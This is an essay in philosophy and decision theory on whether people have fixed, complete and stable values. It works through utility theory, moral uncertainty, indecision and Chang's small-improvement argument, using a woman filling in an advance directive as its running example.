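# Uncertain and underspecified values in human practical reasoning, and what they imply about fixed values

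## Values, preferences and the idea of a fixed set

Many theories of practical reasoning (reasoning about what to do) in philosophy, economics and psychology assume that a person facing a choice already has values to consult. On this view, she knows, or could find out, what matters to her and how much, and she decides by working out which option serves it best. But people often face questions on which they seem to have no such definite values. A patient may have to choose between two treatments she first heard of last week, or a pollster may ask a voter for his opinion of a law he has never thought about. In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012) hold that people cannot know what they want in all possible situations and have to build specific preferences out of more basic values. If this is right, theories that assume a finished set of values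 need at least some correction, and how much depends on what they claim.

### Values, ends and preferences

According to Gregory in *Choices and Preferences*, economists usually use "value" to mean something they can express in dollars, psychologists use it to mean a combination of cognitive and emotional processes, and most other people use it to mean that something matters to them. The everyday use is closest to the one philosophers need. In this sense, a *value* is something, such as honesty or the welfare of one's children, that a person treats as worth pursuing, protecting or honouring and uses to assess her options. An *end* is an aim she pursues, such as finishing a degree. A *final end* is one she pursues for its own sake and not as a step towards something else.

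A *preference* is an attitude that ranks one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* distinguishes it from related concepts in three ways. A preference is an evaluation, so it differs from a belief about facts. It belongs to someone, so it differs from the claim that one thing is better than another regardless of what anyone thinks. It relates two items, whereas "good" and "desired" apply to one at a time.

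A person can have a value without having the preferences one might expect to follow from it. For example, a woman building a house may care about cost, sustainability, beauty and safety from fire. Her architect knows this and shows her two designs. The timber one is more sustainable and more beautiful, and the concrete one is cheaper and safer. He still cannot tell which she prefers. She can easily rank the designs on each aspect, and philosophers call these rankings partial preferences. Her total preference is her ranking of the two houses with everything taken into account, and to reach it she needs a view of how much beauty counts against cost, in this house and at these prices. Authors who work with partial preferences mostly assume that the total preference follows from them by aggregation, for instance by adding up weighted numerical scores. But the weights are a further fact about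 her, beyond the four things she cares about, and it is an open question whether she has them before she looks at the drawings.

### The advance directive

An advance directive is a document in which a person states which medical treatments she would want if she lost the capacity to decide. A healthy woman filling one in might come to a question she had not expected: if she had severe dementia and caught pneumonia, would she want doctors to treat the pneumonia or only keep her comfortable? Antibiotics may cure the pneumonia but would not treat the dementia, so her answer could decide whether she lives on with severe dementia.

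Suppose a patient cares about continued life and also about dignity, which for her includes not depending on strangers for every bodily need. Until now the two have rarely conflicted, and she has never weighed them for a state in which she might no longer recognise her own children. Suppose too that her doctor answers all her medical questions, so any remaining hesitation is not due to ignorance of the facts. Life and dignity are among her values, and sparing her children the decision is one of her ends. The doctor needs her to give a preference between treatment and comfort care.

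### Four claims about her values

In *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, the legal scholar Hill (2008) defines having fixed preferences as having a complete and stable rank ordering of what one wants, which dictates one's choices. Theories that start from such an ordering usually also assume that it exists before anyone asks about it and that the way they ask does not affect it. A *fixed-values model*, then, is any model on which a person's values are determinate before the question comes up, complete, stable over time, and independent of how others elicit them. Each of these four claims could be false while the others are true.

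If the woman's values are determinate, her ranking of treatment and comfort care exists before she opens the form, and the question only reveals it. Her answer is correct or mistaken, as her report of her blood type would be. If she hesitates, she is searching for that ranking. If she writes "treat" and crosses it out a minute later, having learned nothing new, at least one of the two answers was mistaken. Determinacy does not require that she could have put her ranking into words. *Knowing What You Want* (1988), a chapter on the measurement of values, calls it an "article of faith" among researchers that people have reasonably well-defined opinions about what is desirable, even if they have never formulated them, and that careful questioning can draw them out.

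Completeness is the condition that, of any two options, a person prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. To meet it, the woman must have a ranking for the item about pneumonia, for moderate dementia, for tablets at home against a drip in hospital, and for every other pair of outcomes that anyone could describe to her. She may leave a box empty because she is tired, or because either course would suit her equally well, but not because she has no ranking. Values could be determinate without covering every pair. Or a person could rank any pair, but only once someone had presented it to her. Hill considers the second possibility and finds that rational choice theory can accommodate it, but that if people have orderings only at the moment of choice, the theory comes close to a tautology and is of little use.

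Stability is the claim that matters most for an advance directive, since doctors may apply the woman's answer twenty years later, when she can no longer revise it. Her values can be stable even if her answer changes when she learns something new. Someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes fluoride prevents cavities may change brands if she stops believing it, while caring about her teeth as much as ever. Similarly, the woman might switch from "treat" to "do not treat" on hearing how much a hospital stay distresses people with dementia, without any change in her underlying values. Her values would have changed if, at eighty, she had all the same beliefs but cared less about dignity. Some authors hold that all apparent changes of preference come from changes in belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences disagrees, partly because people outgrow their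 favourite childhood activities, and it would be strange to attribute this entirely to new beliefs about those activities.

The psychology of choice has a more technical version of independence of elicitation, called invariance. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* divides it into two requirements. Description invariance requires that a person's preference not depend on which of several equivalent descriptions of the options she hears, and procedure invariance requires that it not depend on how she expresses it. So the woman should give the same answer whether her doctor tells her that a treatment cures 80 per cent of patients or that it fails 20 per cent. She should also give the same ranking whether she ticks a box, scores each outcome from 0 to 100, or discusses the matter for an hour, provided the discussion gives her no new information. Different answers would count directly against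 independence but only indirectly against determinacy, because she might have had a ranking all along that one of the methods distorted.

### Where the model comes from

Through most of the nineteenth century, economists largely agreed that people pursue pleasure, and they treated preference as a by-product: a person prefers one thing to another if it gives her more pleasure. According to the same encyclopedia entry, Irving Fisher in 1892 and Vilfredo Pareto in 1909 changed this. Pareto argued that nobody could measure amounts of pleasure accurately, so social scientists should study only the order in which a person ranks things. Economists came to treat the ranking as basic and utility as a number derived from it. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, with no reference to the mind, but economists have mostly not followed him.

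Utility is a number that stands for an option's place in a person's ranking. Of any two numbers, one is larger or they are equal, so the numbers can match her ranking exactly only if it is complete, meaning that for any two options, she ranks one higher or ranks them equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that, for a finite set of options, a utility function that represents the person's preferences exists if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are transitive if, whenever she ranks B at least as high as A and C at least as high as B, she also ranks C at least as high as A.

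Such a function records only order. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to measure the distances between options as well, by adding lotteries to the options. In the encyclopedia's example, someone ranks three holidays, with Amsterdam lowest, then Bangkok, then Cardiff. We assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff, then offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, varying the odds until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, the lottery is worth 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, and so is Bangkok. Her utility function is therefore 0, 3/4, 1. The end points are arbitrary, and 1, 4, 5 would serve as well, because it also places Bangkok three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

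The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states when this procedure is sure to work. The earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* lists four conditions. Preferences over lotteries must be complete and transitive. They must also be continuous, which means that if she ranks Bangkok between the other two, some lottery over those two is exactly as good to her as Bangkok. Finally, they must satisfy independence, which means that if two lotteries share the same chance of the same prize, that shared part makes no difference to which she prefers. A person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function represents her as maximising expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

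The theorem shows that people have utility functions if their preferences meet certain conditions, including completeness. To put a number on surviving pneumonia with severe dementia, an interviewer would have to ask the woman to compare that outcome with gambles between something she ranks above it and something she ranks below it. She has never made comparisons of this kind. If she has no answer to some of them, many utility functions will fit the answers she does have, and none of them will be the right one. Some philosophers have developed theories of choice for such incomplete orderings. The axioms also don't specify whether preferences stay the same over time or under questioning. Researchers have to assume stability and independence when they apply the theorem, because building a utility function from a long series of questions requires a ranking that does not shift from one question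 to the next. Slovic states explicitly that a person's preferences cannot be represented as utility maximisation unless they are stable across equivalent descriptions and methods.

The model's other root is in philosophy. On the Humean view, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, desires move people to act, and they use reason to find the means. Decision theory fits this view well. In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma reports that many read the requirement to maximise expected utility as a definition of instrumental rationality, which consists in taking the appropriate means to one's ends, "whatever those ends may be". Her example is whether to spend a year living on a boat. She thinks there is an even chance that the boat is seaworthy. Life aboard is worth 200 to her if it is and 20 if it is not, while staying at home is worth 100 either way. Living on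 the boat therefore has the higher expected utility, 110 against 100. All the uncertainty in this calculation is about the boat. The figures 200, 20 and 100 are taken as given, and working out what they should be is not part of the reasoning.

The advance directive presents the opposite problem, since the doctor has dealt with the facts but the woman has no definite values to assign to the outcomes. A Humean can accept this, because the claim that reason does not supply a person's ends does not imply that those ends are precise, exhaustive and unchanging. Desires may be as vague as anything else in the mind. But the Humean picture does encourage people to treat ends as already in place when reasoning starts. Some philosophers reject the picture for that reason, because they think people can deliberate about ends by making a vague aim more definite.

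### Three readings of the model

The plausibility of the fixed-values model depends a good deal on whether one reads it as a description of people's minds, a summary of their choices, or a standard of rationality.

As a description of minds, completeness is a claim about a person's attitudes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists understand preference this way, as a kind of judgement that explains a person's choices and is distinct from them. On this reading, completeness looks doubtful even before any experiment. Thoma asks her readers to imagine someone who has lived in Germany all her life and has no preference between living in Nebraska and living in Wyoming. She has heard of both places but has never considered the question. She doesn't prefer either one, but she also hasn't compared them and judged them equally good.

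Economists who work with revealed preference read the model as a summary of choices. On this reading, a person prefers A to B if she chooses A, or would choose it, when she could have B. Completeness is then guaranteed, provided that she cannot avoid choosing. The woman will tick one box or the other, and if she ticks neither, her doctors will follow some default, which can be counted as her choice. Determinacy is almost as easy to secure if "would choose" is enough, because there may well be a fact about which box she would tick today even if she has never considered the matter. But a disposition to tick a box is not much to call a value. The reading also does not distinguish a woman who finds the two courses equally good from one who cannot compare them. Nor does it cover preferences between things nobody can choose between, such as a ticket holder's preference for one lottery prize over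 another. And people choose out of commitment to traditions and moral rules as well as concern for their own welfare, a point the encyclopedia takes from the economist Amartya Sen. The woman might tick "treat" because her church teaches it, and her doctors could not tell from her choice alone whether she thought the treatment good for her.

On the remaining reading, the model is a standard of rationality. It then implies that the woman falls short in some way if her values are incomplete or inconsistent, but nothing about what her values are actually like. Many philosophers resist the demand for completeness. They think rationality constrains the judgements a person holds but does not require her to have a judgement on everything. Most decision theorists have settled on a weaker demand from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, that a person's preferences be coherently extendible. This means it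 should be possible to fill the gaps without breaking any of the other rules, above all transitivity. By that test the woman can leave the box blank and be perfectly rational, although her doctors would still not know what to do.

These readings are easy to confuse, and a defender of the model can switch between them. When psychologists produce evidence that people lack complete and stable preferences, the defender can reply that he only meant to summarise choices, or to say how a rational person would choose. Hill observes that economists make both a descriptive and a normative claim, and that their critics have mostly attacked the descriptive one. Many of these critics describe the departures they find as anomalies or mistakes, which keeps the model as the standard for what a person's preferences ought to be.

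## Not knowing what one values and having no settled value

Suppose the woman with the advance directive leaves the question about pneumonia blank and tells her doctor, "I don't know what I want." She might have a ranking she has not yet found, as the fixed-values model implies, or she might have none. *Value uncertainty* is not knowing what one values, or what is valuable, where there is a fact to know. An *underspecified value* is one whose content does not determine an answer to some question it bears on. The difference matters to her doctor because asking more questions may uncover an existing ranking but can at most help her form a new one.

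### What "I don't know what I want" can mean

Her difficulty may be with the facts. She may not know how distressing untreated pneumonia is, or how often people with severe dementia recover from it. If she would choose at once on learning this, her ranking of the possible outcomes is already complete, and she only needs to know which treatment leads to which outcome. Standard decision theory handles this case well.

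She may instead already have a value that she does not know about. For thirty years she has told her friends that she would rather die than have a stranger feed her. Yet when she nursed her own mother through dementia, she thought her mother's life was still worth living, and she felt relieved each time an infection cleared. Her daughter might infer, before she realises it, that she puts staying alive first. An honest look at her own past might help her see this, but more medical information would not.

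Or she may know what she cares about and doubt whether she is right to care about it. She hates the thought of dependence but suspects that this is vanity, and she wonders whether a life without memory can still be good for the person living it. She is uncertain about what is truly valuable, and self-knowledge alone will not remove that uncertainty. Whether there is anything for her to find out depends on whether some things are valuable regardless of anyone's attitudes. Someone who denies this has to interpret her doubt differently, perhaps as doubt about what she would care about if she thought harder.

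She could also know all these things and still have no answer, because one of her values is vague. She has always taken dignity to rule out having strangers wash her. Perhaps nothing she has thought, said or done settles whether it also rules out being washed by a nurse she has known for five years, once she no longer minds. She would then lack an answer even if dignity were the only thing she cared about.

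Conflict between values is a separate problem. She may have a definite idea of dignity, which favours comfort care, and an equally definite concern for continued life, which favours treatment, but no view of how much of one to give up for the other. Conflict doesn't always leave this gap, since a man who wants both to sleep late and to catch an early train usually knows which matters more to him.

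Finally, she may have no value on the matter. The form might ask whether a laboratory may keep samples of her blood, which she has never thought about. Life, dignity and sparing her children a decision don't seem to bear on it. She is not indifferent, just as the lifelong resident of Germany who has never considered Nebraska or Wyoming is not indifferent between them.

A real patient may well be in several of these conditions at once. After her doctor has explained the facts, she may still be unable to answer because of the conflict between life and dignity.

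### Gaps with one resolution, several or none

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2001), in *Preference logic*, sorted incomplete preferences by how a person could complete them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the same division. A gap is *uniquely resolvable* if there is exactly one way to fill it. The most natural cause is a lack of knowledge or reflection. The person has a complete ranking behind the apparently incomplete one and can reach it by observation, introspection or inference. A gap is *multiply resolvable* if there are several ways to fill it and nothing yet determines which she will adopt. It is *irresolvable* if she cannot fill it, most naturally because the options have advantages that she cannot compare on a common scale. The encyclopedia's examples of irresolvable gaps are the choice between the death of a friend and the deaths of two acquaintances, and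 the choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

A hidden fixed ranking fits only unique resolvability, where there is one correct way to complete a person's preferences. If the woman already ranks treatment above comfort care, a process that leads her to the opposite answer has either misled her or changed her values. If she could reach either answer without error and without changing her original values, those values did not rank the two. If no amount of reflection would produce an answer, the natural conclusion is that she has no ranking. A defender of the model could reply that she has a ranking she can never discover, but would then need some other reason to believe it exists.

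The converse does not hold, because a gap can close in only one way even if the person had no hidden ranking. Suppose every patient who discusses the form with a certain persuasive doctor chooses comfort care. Their gaps all close the same way in practice, but the doctor may be the cause. This pattern is evidence of a hidden ranking only if the process that closes the gap could have revealed a different ranking, had the person had one.

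Not knowing a value one already has is the clearest case of a uniquely resolvable gap. A vague value often leaves a multiply resolvable gap, since the woman could draw the boundary of dignity in more than one place and be equally faithful to what she cared about before. Having no value on the matter also leaves a multiply resolvable gap if she could come to care about it in different ways. A conflict between values could leave any kind of gap. She may have a definite trade-off between life and dignity that she hasn't noticed, she may be able to settle on one of several trade-offs, or she may never manage to compare the two values.

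Jeffrey's test of coherent extendibility does not separate these cases. If the only gap in the woman's preferences is between treatment and comfort care, ranking either one first would break no rule of consistency, even if she could never bring herself to endorse one of those rankings. Many gaps also never need filling. In the encyclopedia's example, someone choosing among five objects who knows that she prefers A to all the others need not rank B, C, D and E. Similarly, if the woman most wants to stay at home with a nurse, and she can, she need not decide which of four hospitals she likes least.

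### Uncertainty between moral views

Some philosophers have adapted decision theory to handle uncertainty about what is truly valuable. A person assigns a probability, or credence, to each moral view she takes seriously. Each option has a number under each view, its *choiceworthiness*, which measures how strongly that view favours choosing it. She multiplies each number by her credence in the view, adds the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. MacAskill and Ord (2018) defend this rule in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, holding that people should follow it "when it is possible to do so".

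Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, illustrates it with a lottery winner who wants to give away much of the money. She has credence 0.4 in an impartial view that tells her to do the most good, and 0.6 in a view on which she has special obligations to her family. The impartial view gives 1000 to a donation to the charity Malaria Consortium and 10 to a gift to her relatives. The family view gives 40 to the donation and 60 to the gift. The totals are:

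Malaria Consortium: 0.4 × 1000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424

Family: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40

She should therefore give to the charity, although the view she thinks more likely to be true favors giving to her relatives. Supporters of the rule consider it an advantage that the stakes count as well as the probabilities, just as drivers wear seatbelts although they think a crash unlikely. They also argue that people do not need one decision theory for the weather and another for elections, so they should not need a special one for morality. *What ought to be our response to moral uncertainty* (2023) replies that risk analysts often treat different kinds of uncertainty differently, such as chance in the world and gaps in knowledge.

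But the calculation needs definite numbers from each view, on an interval scale, where one difference in value can be twice another. Many moral views don't provide such numbers. Makins points out that the Ten Commandments do not assign 10 to keeping the Sabbath and −50 to coveting, or even rank acts by how well they satisfy the commandments. Some views also leave particular cases open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill an innocent person and has to judge an act with a minuscule risk of killing one.

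Even if each moral view assigns numbers to the options, the person needs a common unit to combine them. As with the utilities of the three holidays, the unit is arbitrary, so we can divide the impartial view's numbers by 100 without changing the view. It then assigns 10 to the charity and 0.1 to the family. The totals become 28 and 36.04, and the lottery winner should give to her family. Neither moral view determines which scale is right. A related problem, which Makins calls swamping, is that a view with large enough differences between options can determine the result even if the person is almost certain that the view is false.

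The advance directive shows what happens if one of the views is underspecified. Suppose the woman has credence 0.3 in the view that life is sacred, which gives 100 to treatment and 20 to comfort care, and credence 0.7 in a view centred on dignity, which gives 40 to treatment and 80 to comfort care. If the two scales share a unit, treatment scores 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 = 58 and comfort care scores 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 80 = 62, so she should choose comfort care. But suppose her idea of dignity is too vague to fix the 40, and any number from 30 to 50 would fit it equally well. Treatment could then score anything from 51 to 65, above or below comfort care's 62, so the rule doesn't determine which option she should choose. Assigning probabilities to the numbers from 30 to 50 would help only if one of them were correct and she didn't know which. *Introducing the Argumentative Turn in Policy Analysis*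 makes the general point that the standard method of maximising expected value is unusable where values are undetermined.

Makins proposes that the person ask how much she would desire an option if a theory were true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to it. She can then include theories that don't assign numbers, and weigh moral demands against her own interests. But she has to supply the numbers herself, and if she has no settled trade-off between life and dignity, she may have no definite desire to report, even supposing the dignity view is true.

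### Indecision as uncertainty about one's own choice

Peterson (2007), in *Om velighet* ("On indecision"), tries to build a theory for people who have no ranking to discover. His example is a customer in a Cambridge pub who cannot decide between Coca-Cola and Fanta. The customer has drunk both many times, and he might stay undecided even if he knew everything about them. Peterson rejects the psychologist Duncan Luce's 1959 suggestion that an undecided person has a true preference but fails to detect it. He sees no independent reason to believe in such hidden preferences, and we never observe them if the customer stays undecided. If the customer suddenly becomes sure that he wants Fanta, his preference may simply have changed. Indecision also comes in degrees, whereas a hidden preference either favours Fanta or does not. Peterson finds it coherent but needlessly complicated to reply that the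 degrees measure how sure the customer is about his hidden preference.

On his own account, not knowing what one wants is not knowing what one will choose. An undecided person neither prefers one option nor values them equally, but there is a probability that she will choose each. The closer it is to 0 or 1, the less undecided she is. Peterson writes *x* >ₚ *y* to mean that the person's probability of choosing *x* over *y* is *p*. It follows that she has probability 1 − *p* of choosing *y* over *x*. If her probability of choosing *y* over *z* is *q*, her probability of choosing *x* over *z* should be

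*pq* / [*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)].

With *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.6, this comes to 0.42/0.54, or about 0.78. Luce derived the formula from the axiom that adding options to a menu does not change the relative chances of choosing any two already on it. He meant the axiom as a hypothesis about behaviour, but Peterson makes it a requirement of rationality. Peterson can also use a range of probabilities where the evidence does not fix one, and he counts two options as fully incomparable when the range runs from 0 to 1. When a person is equally likely to choose either of two options, he distinguishes indifference from indecision by asking whether a slight improvement to one would make the person certain to choose it.

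She cannot yet work out what to do from these probabilities alone. For that, Peterson treats an undecided person as two people with different tastes, each with a complete utility function, and weights each function by the probability that she will choose the option it ranks higher. Suppose the customer has a 0.7 probability of choosing Fanta. One of his utility functions gives Fanta 10 and Coca-Cola 6, and the other gives them 5 and 7. Fanta is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5, and Coca-Cola 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 = 6.3, so he has reason to be dissatisfied if he chooses Coca-Cola. Peterson leaves open how far such numbers can be used to make a decision rather than to evaluate one.

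The rule has the same weakness as the calculation about moral views. It replaces the single hidden ranking with two definite ones, both with numbers on a shared scale. Someone whose idea of dignity is vague may not have even one such ranking. Wanting an option and predicting that one will choose it are also less closely linked than Peterson's account suggests. The woman might be sure that she will tick "treat", because she always does what her doctor seems to expect, and still have no idea whether she wants treatment.

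The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that a person who is deliberating should not assign probabilities to the options she is choosing between. We usually measure someone's probability for an event by finding the price at which she considers a bet on it fair. If she would pay 10 kronor for a bet that pays 30, her probability is 1/3. This method fails for bets on one's own choices. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, reconstructs Spohn's argument with an agent who prefers B to A but would switch to A for a net gain above 4. She will pay 10 for a bet that pays 15 if she does A, since she can then do A and gain 5. She will refuse to pay 4 for one that pays 6, because the gain is only 2. The price is two thirds of the prize in both cases, yet she accepts only the first bet, so no fixed ratio measures how likely she thinks she is to do A.

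Levi argues instead that someone who prefers *a* to *b* can guarantee that she wins a bet on *a* by choosing it, so she should be willing to pay any price up to the full prize. If that price measures her probability, she is certain that she will choose *a*. But Levi holds that an option she is certain not to choose is no longer open to her. Only rational options would then remain, and principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) adds that such probabilities need not be incoherent as long as nobody uses them to calculate expected values, but he considers them a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

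Rabinowicz accepts that betting prices fail as a measure here, but concludes only that an agent's probabilities may not match her willingness to bet. He compares Levi's agent to a motorist behind a slow car who is willing to swerve and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he might fail to swerve. Similarly, she may be willing to do A and bet on it, but unwilling to take the bet alone if she doubts that she will do A. Levi replies that she controls both parts, so there is no room for the doubt. Rabinowicz also suggests that such probabilities can be useful, because a deliberator can spend less time on options she is unlikely to choose. Peterson compares the bets to a cold thermometer that cools the coffee it measures, and proposes keeping them too small to affect the choice.

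Rabinowicz seems right that a person can have expectations about her own choice that no bet measures well. But Levi's point about usefulness is a serious problem for Peterson's decision rule, which uses such probabilities to help evaluate the options. We can change the customer's numbers so that one utility function gives Fanta 10 and Coca-Cola 9, and the other gives them 5 and 10. With a 0.7 probability of choosing Fanta, the weighted values are 8.5 for Fanta and 9.3 for Coca-Cola. If he expects to follow the rule, he should now expect to choose Coca-Cola, so the 0.7 used in the calculation no longer matches his expectation. But none of this is evidence that he has a hidden ranking. An observer could still estimate how likely he is to choose each drink, and Peterson's reasons for doubting that he has a true preference don't depend on the probabilities.

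### Signs of uncertainty and of indeterminacy

Both conditions can leave a form blank, but checking whether information settles the matter can help distinguish them. If the woman chooses immediately on hearing that her doctors can relieve the distress of pneumonia, she was probably uncertain about the facts. If she is still undecided after they have answered every question, she may have no ranking. But a visit to a dementia ward might settle her answer by frightening her into a new preference. She might also stay undecided even if she has a ranking, because no amount of medical information would reveal a preference for life that she has hidden from herself.

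Another sign is whether she gives the same answer when asked in different ways. She might tick a box today, score the outcomes next week, and talk the question over with her daughter a month later. If she chooses "comfort care" each time, it looks as if something stable in her produced all three answers. Some philosophers go further and define a person's values as the answers that such methods would agree on if she had full information. Matching answers are weaker evidence if she remembers ticking the box and wants to be consistent. Her answers can also differ even though she has a settled ranking, for example if she finds the scores confusing.

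Whether she could be wrong about what she wants also seems relevant. If she can intelligibly say, "I thought I wanted treatment, but I was mistaken," there was apparently a fact about what she wanted. But people also say such things after their values have changed, and they may be reading their present values into the past. Vague values cause a further difficulty, because someone can be wrong about the clear cases even if there is no fact about the unclear ones. There may be no fact about whether a colour patch between red and orange is red, but anyone who calls it blue is mistaken. Similarly, the woman would be wrong to say that dignity means nothing to her, but this doesn't show that her idea of dignity settles whether a familiar nurse may wash her.

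The last sign is whether settling the question feels like a discovery, as when someone remembers that she hates hospitals, or like a decision, as when she resolves to put life first. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, gives a reason to distrust the feeling of discovery. Williams considers acts where the outcome is indeterminate, including whether the agent will survive to benefit. On this theory, a rational agent has to resolve the indeterminacy arbitrarily, and that resolution then constrains her later choices. Suppose the same holds for the woman's values, and she arbitrarily puts life first on page two of her form. On page five, she may feel she is discovering that she wants treatment for a kidney infection, although she is only applying her earlier choice. The feeling of deciding can also mislead. A man may agonise for a year over whether to marry and experience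 his final yes as a decision, when his friends could have told him from the start that he wanted to.

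## Options that cannot be fully ranked

A person who cannot decide between two options will sometimes stay undecided after one of them gets slightly better. Peterson used this to tell indecision from indifference, and Leonard Savage had used a similar test in 1954. Many philosophers draw the stronger conclusion that a person can know everything she needs to know about two options and still have incomplete preferences, neither preferring one nor being exactly indifferent between them.

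### The small-improvement argument

In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang imagines someone choosing between lemon sorbet and apple pie based only on which tastes better to her right now. She tries both. The sorbet is tart and cold, the pie is sweet and warm, and she judges that neither tastes better. To find out whether they taste equally good, she adds whipped cream to the pie. This definitely improves the pie, but she still judges that neither dessert tastes better. The plain pie and the sorbet were therefore not equally tasty, because if they had been, the improved pie should have tasted better than the sorbet.

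The general argument concerns two options, A and B, and a slightly improved version of A, called A+:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good.
5. Therefore A is not better than B, worse than B, or equally as good as B.

All the comparisons have to be in the same respect, here taste, or "better" could mean different things in different lines. The first three lines are the person's judgements about her options. Line 4 also depends on the principle that if two things are equally good, either can replace the other in any comparison. If A and B were equally good, we could replace A with B in line 2 and get "A+ is better than B", which contradicts line 3.

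The philosopher Ronald de Sousa published the first version, which was about preferences, in 1974. For another version, suppose the doctor of the woman with the advance directive adds a third option, the same treatment given at home by a visiting nurse. She prefers this to treatment in hospital, but she still cannot rank it against comfort care. If she had been exactly indifferent between hospital treatment and comfort care, she should now prefer treatment at home to comfort care.

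### Ignorance, incomparability, parity and vagueness

According to Raleigh's *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, the philosopher Donald Regan thinks a fully rational person would never be justified in making all the judgements that the small improvement argument starts from together. She should say only that she is uncertain how the options compare. On this view, the sorbet and the pie do have places in a complete ranking, but the diner cannot tell what they are.

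Chang replies that on some matters, such as taste and pain, a person has first-personal authority, meaning that her own judgement settles the truth, give or take a small error. Someone choosing between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches might judge that neither hurts less and that they do not hurt equally. Chang (2012), in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, concedes that people rarely have such authority over choices between careers or cities, where the welfare of others also counts. For these choices she relies on what she calls practical certainty. A commuter can be sure enough she turned off the kitchen light that it would be unreasonable to go back and check, though she might need to be surer about the gas. Chang argues that someone can likewise be sure enough that neither of two careers is better and that they are not equally good.

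Chang admits that this case is not conclusive. The diner can easily tell that pie is better with cream, but comparing pie with sorbet is harder. She might slightly prefer the sorbet, by more than the cream adds to the pie, without being able to tell. But as Peterson said of the customer in the pub, we would need an independent reason to believe in this hidden preference. The woman's relief whenever her mother recovered from an infection could be such a reason in her case, since it is some evidence that she puts life first.

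Others accept the judgements and conclude that the options are incomparable. Joseph Raz defended this view in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Incomparability is different from incommensurability, which Chang uses to mean only the lack of a common unit. No unit measures how much a slice of pie and a lifetime's achievement each add to a person's well-being, but the achievement clearly adds more. According to Chang, Raz holds that a choice between incomparable options is justified as long as the chosen option is not worse than any alternative, so the woman could tick either box. Chang objects that if two options cannot be compared in the respect that matters, nothing can justify choosing one over the other.

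She also denies that the argument establishes incomparability. Two options are comparable if some positive relation holds between them, meaning one that describes how they compare and not merely how they don't. Line 5 implies incomparability only if "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only such relations. Chang imagines people who recognise only "better" and "worse", and who therefore call equally good things incomparable. They have overlooked a relation, and perhaps we have too. Her candidate for the one we have missed is *parity*, which holds between comparable options when neither is better and they are not equally good. She holds that a person can create a reason to choose one of these options by committing to it.

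Chang's best-known argument for parity, from *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), uses a chain of small changes. In the dessert example, we start with a burnt, stale pie, which is clearly worse than the sorbet and so comparable with it, and improve it a little at a time until it is the fresh pie. If the fresh pie and the sorbet were incomparable, one of these tiny improvements would have made a comparable pair incomparable, which Chang finds implausible. But this argument closely resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does.

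Vague words produce such chains, and John Broome proposed in 1997 that "better than" is vague. On his view, there may be no fact about whether the pie is better than the sorbet, just as there may be no fact about whether the colour patch between red and orange is red. Line 1 of the small-improvement argument, which states that A is not better than B, would then be unsettled, so the argument fails at the start. Broome relies on what he calls the collapsing principle. By this principle, if it is false that the sorbet is better than the pie, but not false that the pie is better than the sorbet, then the pie is better. Suppose a series of pies runs from awful to superb, with a middle zone of pies that are definitely unranked against the sorbet. The edges of this zone would presumably be vague. At the upper edge, it would be false that the sorbet is better and indeterminate whether the pie is.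 But the principle then implies that the pie is better, which contradicts the indeterminacy. Broome concludes that there is no zone of definitely unranked pies, only a zone of vagueness. Later philosophers have offered counterexamples to the principle.

In *Hard Choices*, Chang gives two reasons for rejecting vagueness as the explanation of why choices are hard. First, the difficulty does not seem to come from the meanings of words. Second, if it is indeterminate what someone should do, she can rationally settle the matter any way she likes, so the choice should not be hard. Williams accepted much the same consequence for acts with indeterminate outcomes. The fact that the choice still feels hard does not seem to refute such views, since a choice can feel hard because so much depends on it.

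These explanations have different consequences for the fixed-values model. If the diner is ignorant, her ranking may be complete. If the desserts are incomparable or on a par, her ranking is incomplete, but it may still be a determinate and stable fact that she ranks neither above the other. If "better" is vague, her values are not determinate.

### Running the argument backwards

Raleigh objects that the argument proves less than its supporters claim. The principle behind line 4, that equally good things can replace each other, implies a form of transitivity. If someone prefers A+ to A and is indifferent between A and B, she must prefer A+ to B. Supporters assume this form of transitivity and conclude that completeness fails, but we could equally well assume completeness instead. The woman prefers neither hospital treatment nor comfort care to the other, so by completeness she is indifferent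 between them. She prefers treatment at home to hospital treatment but not to comfort care, so her preferences are not transitive.

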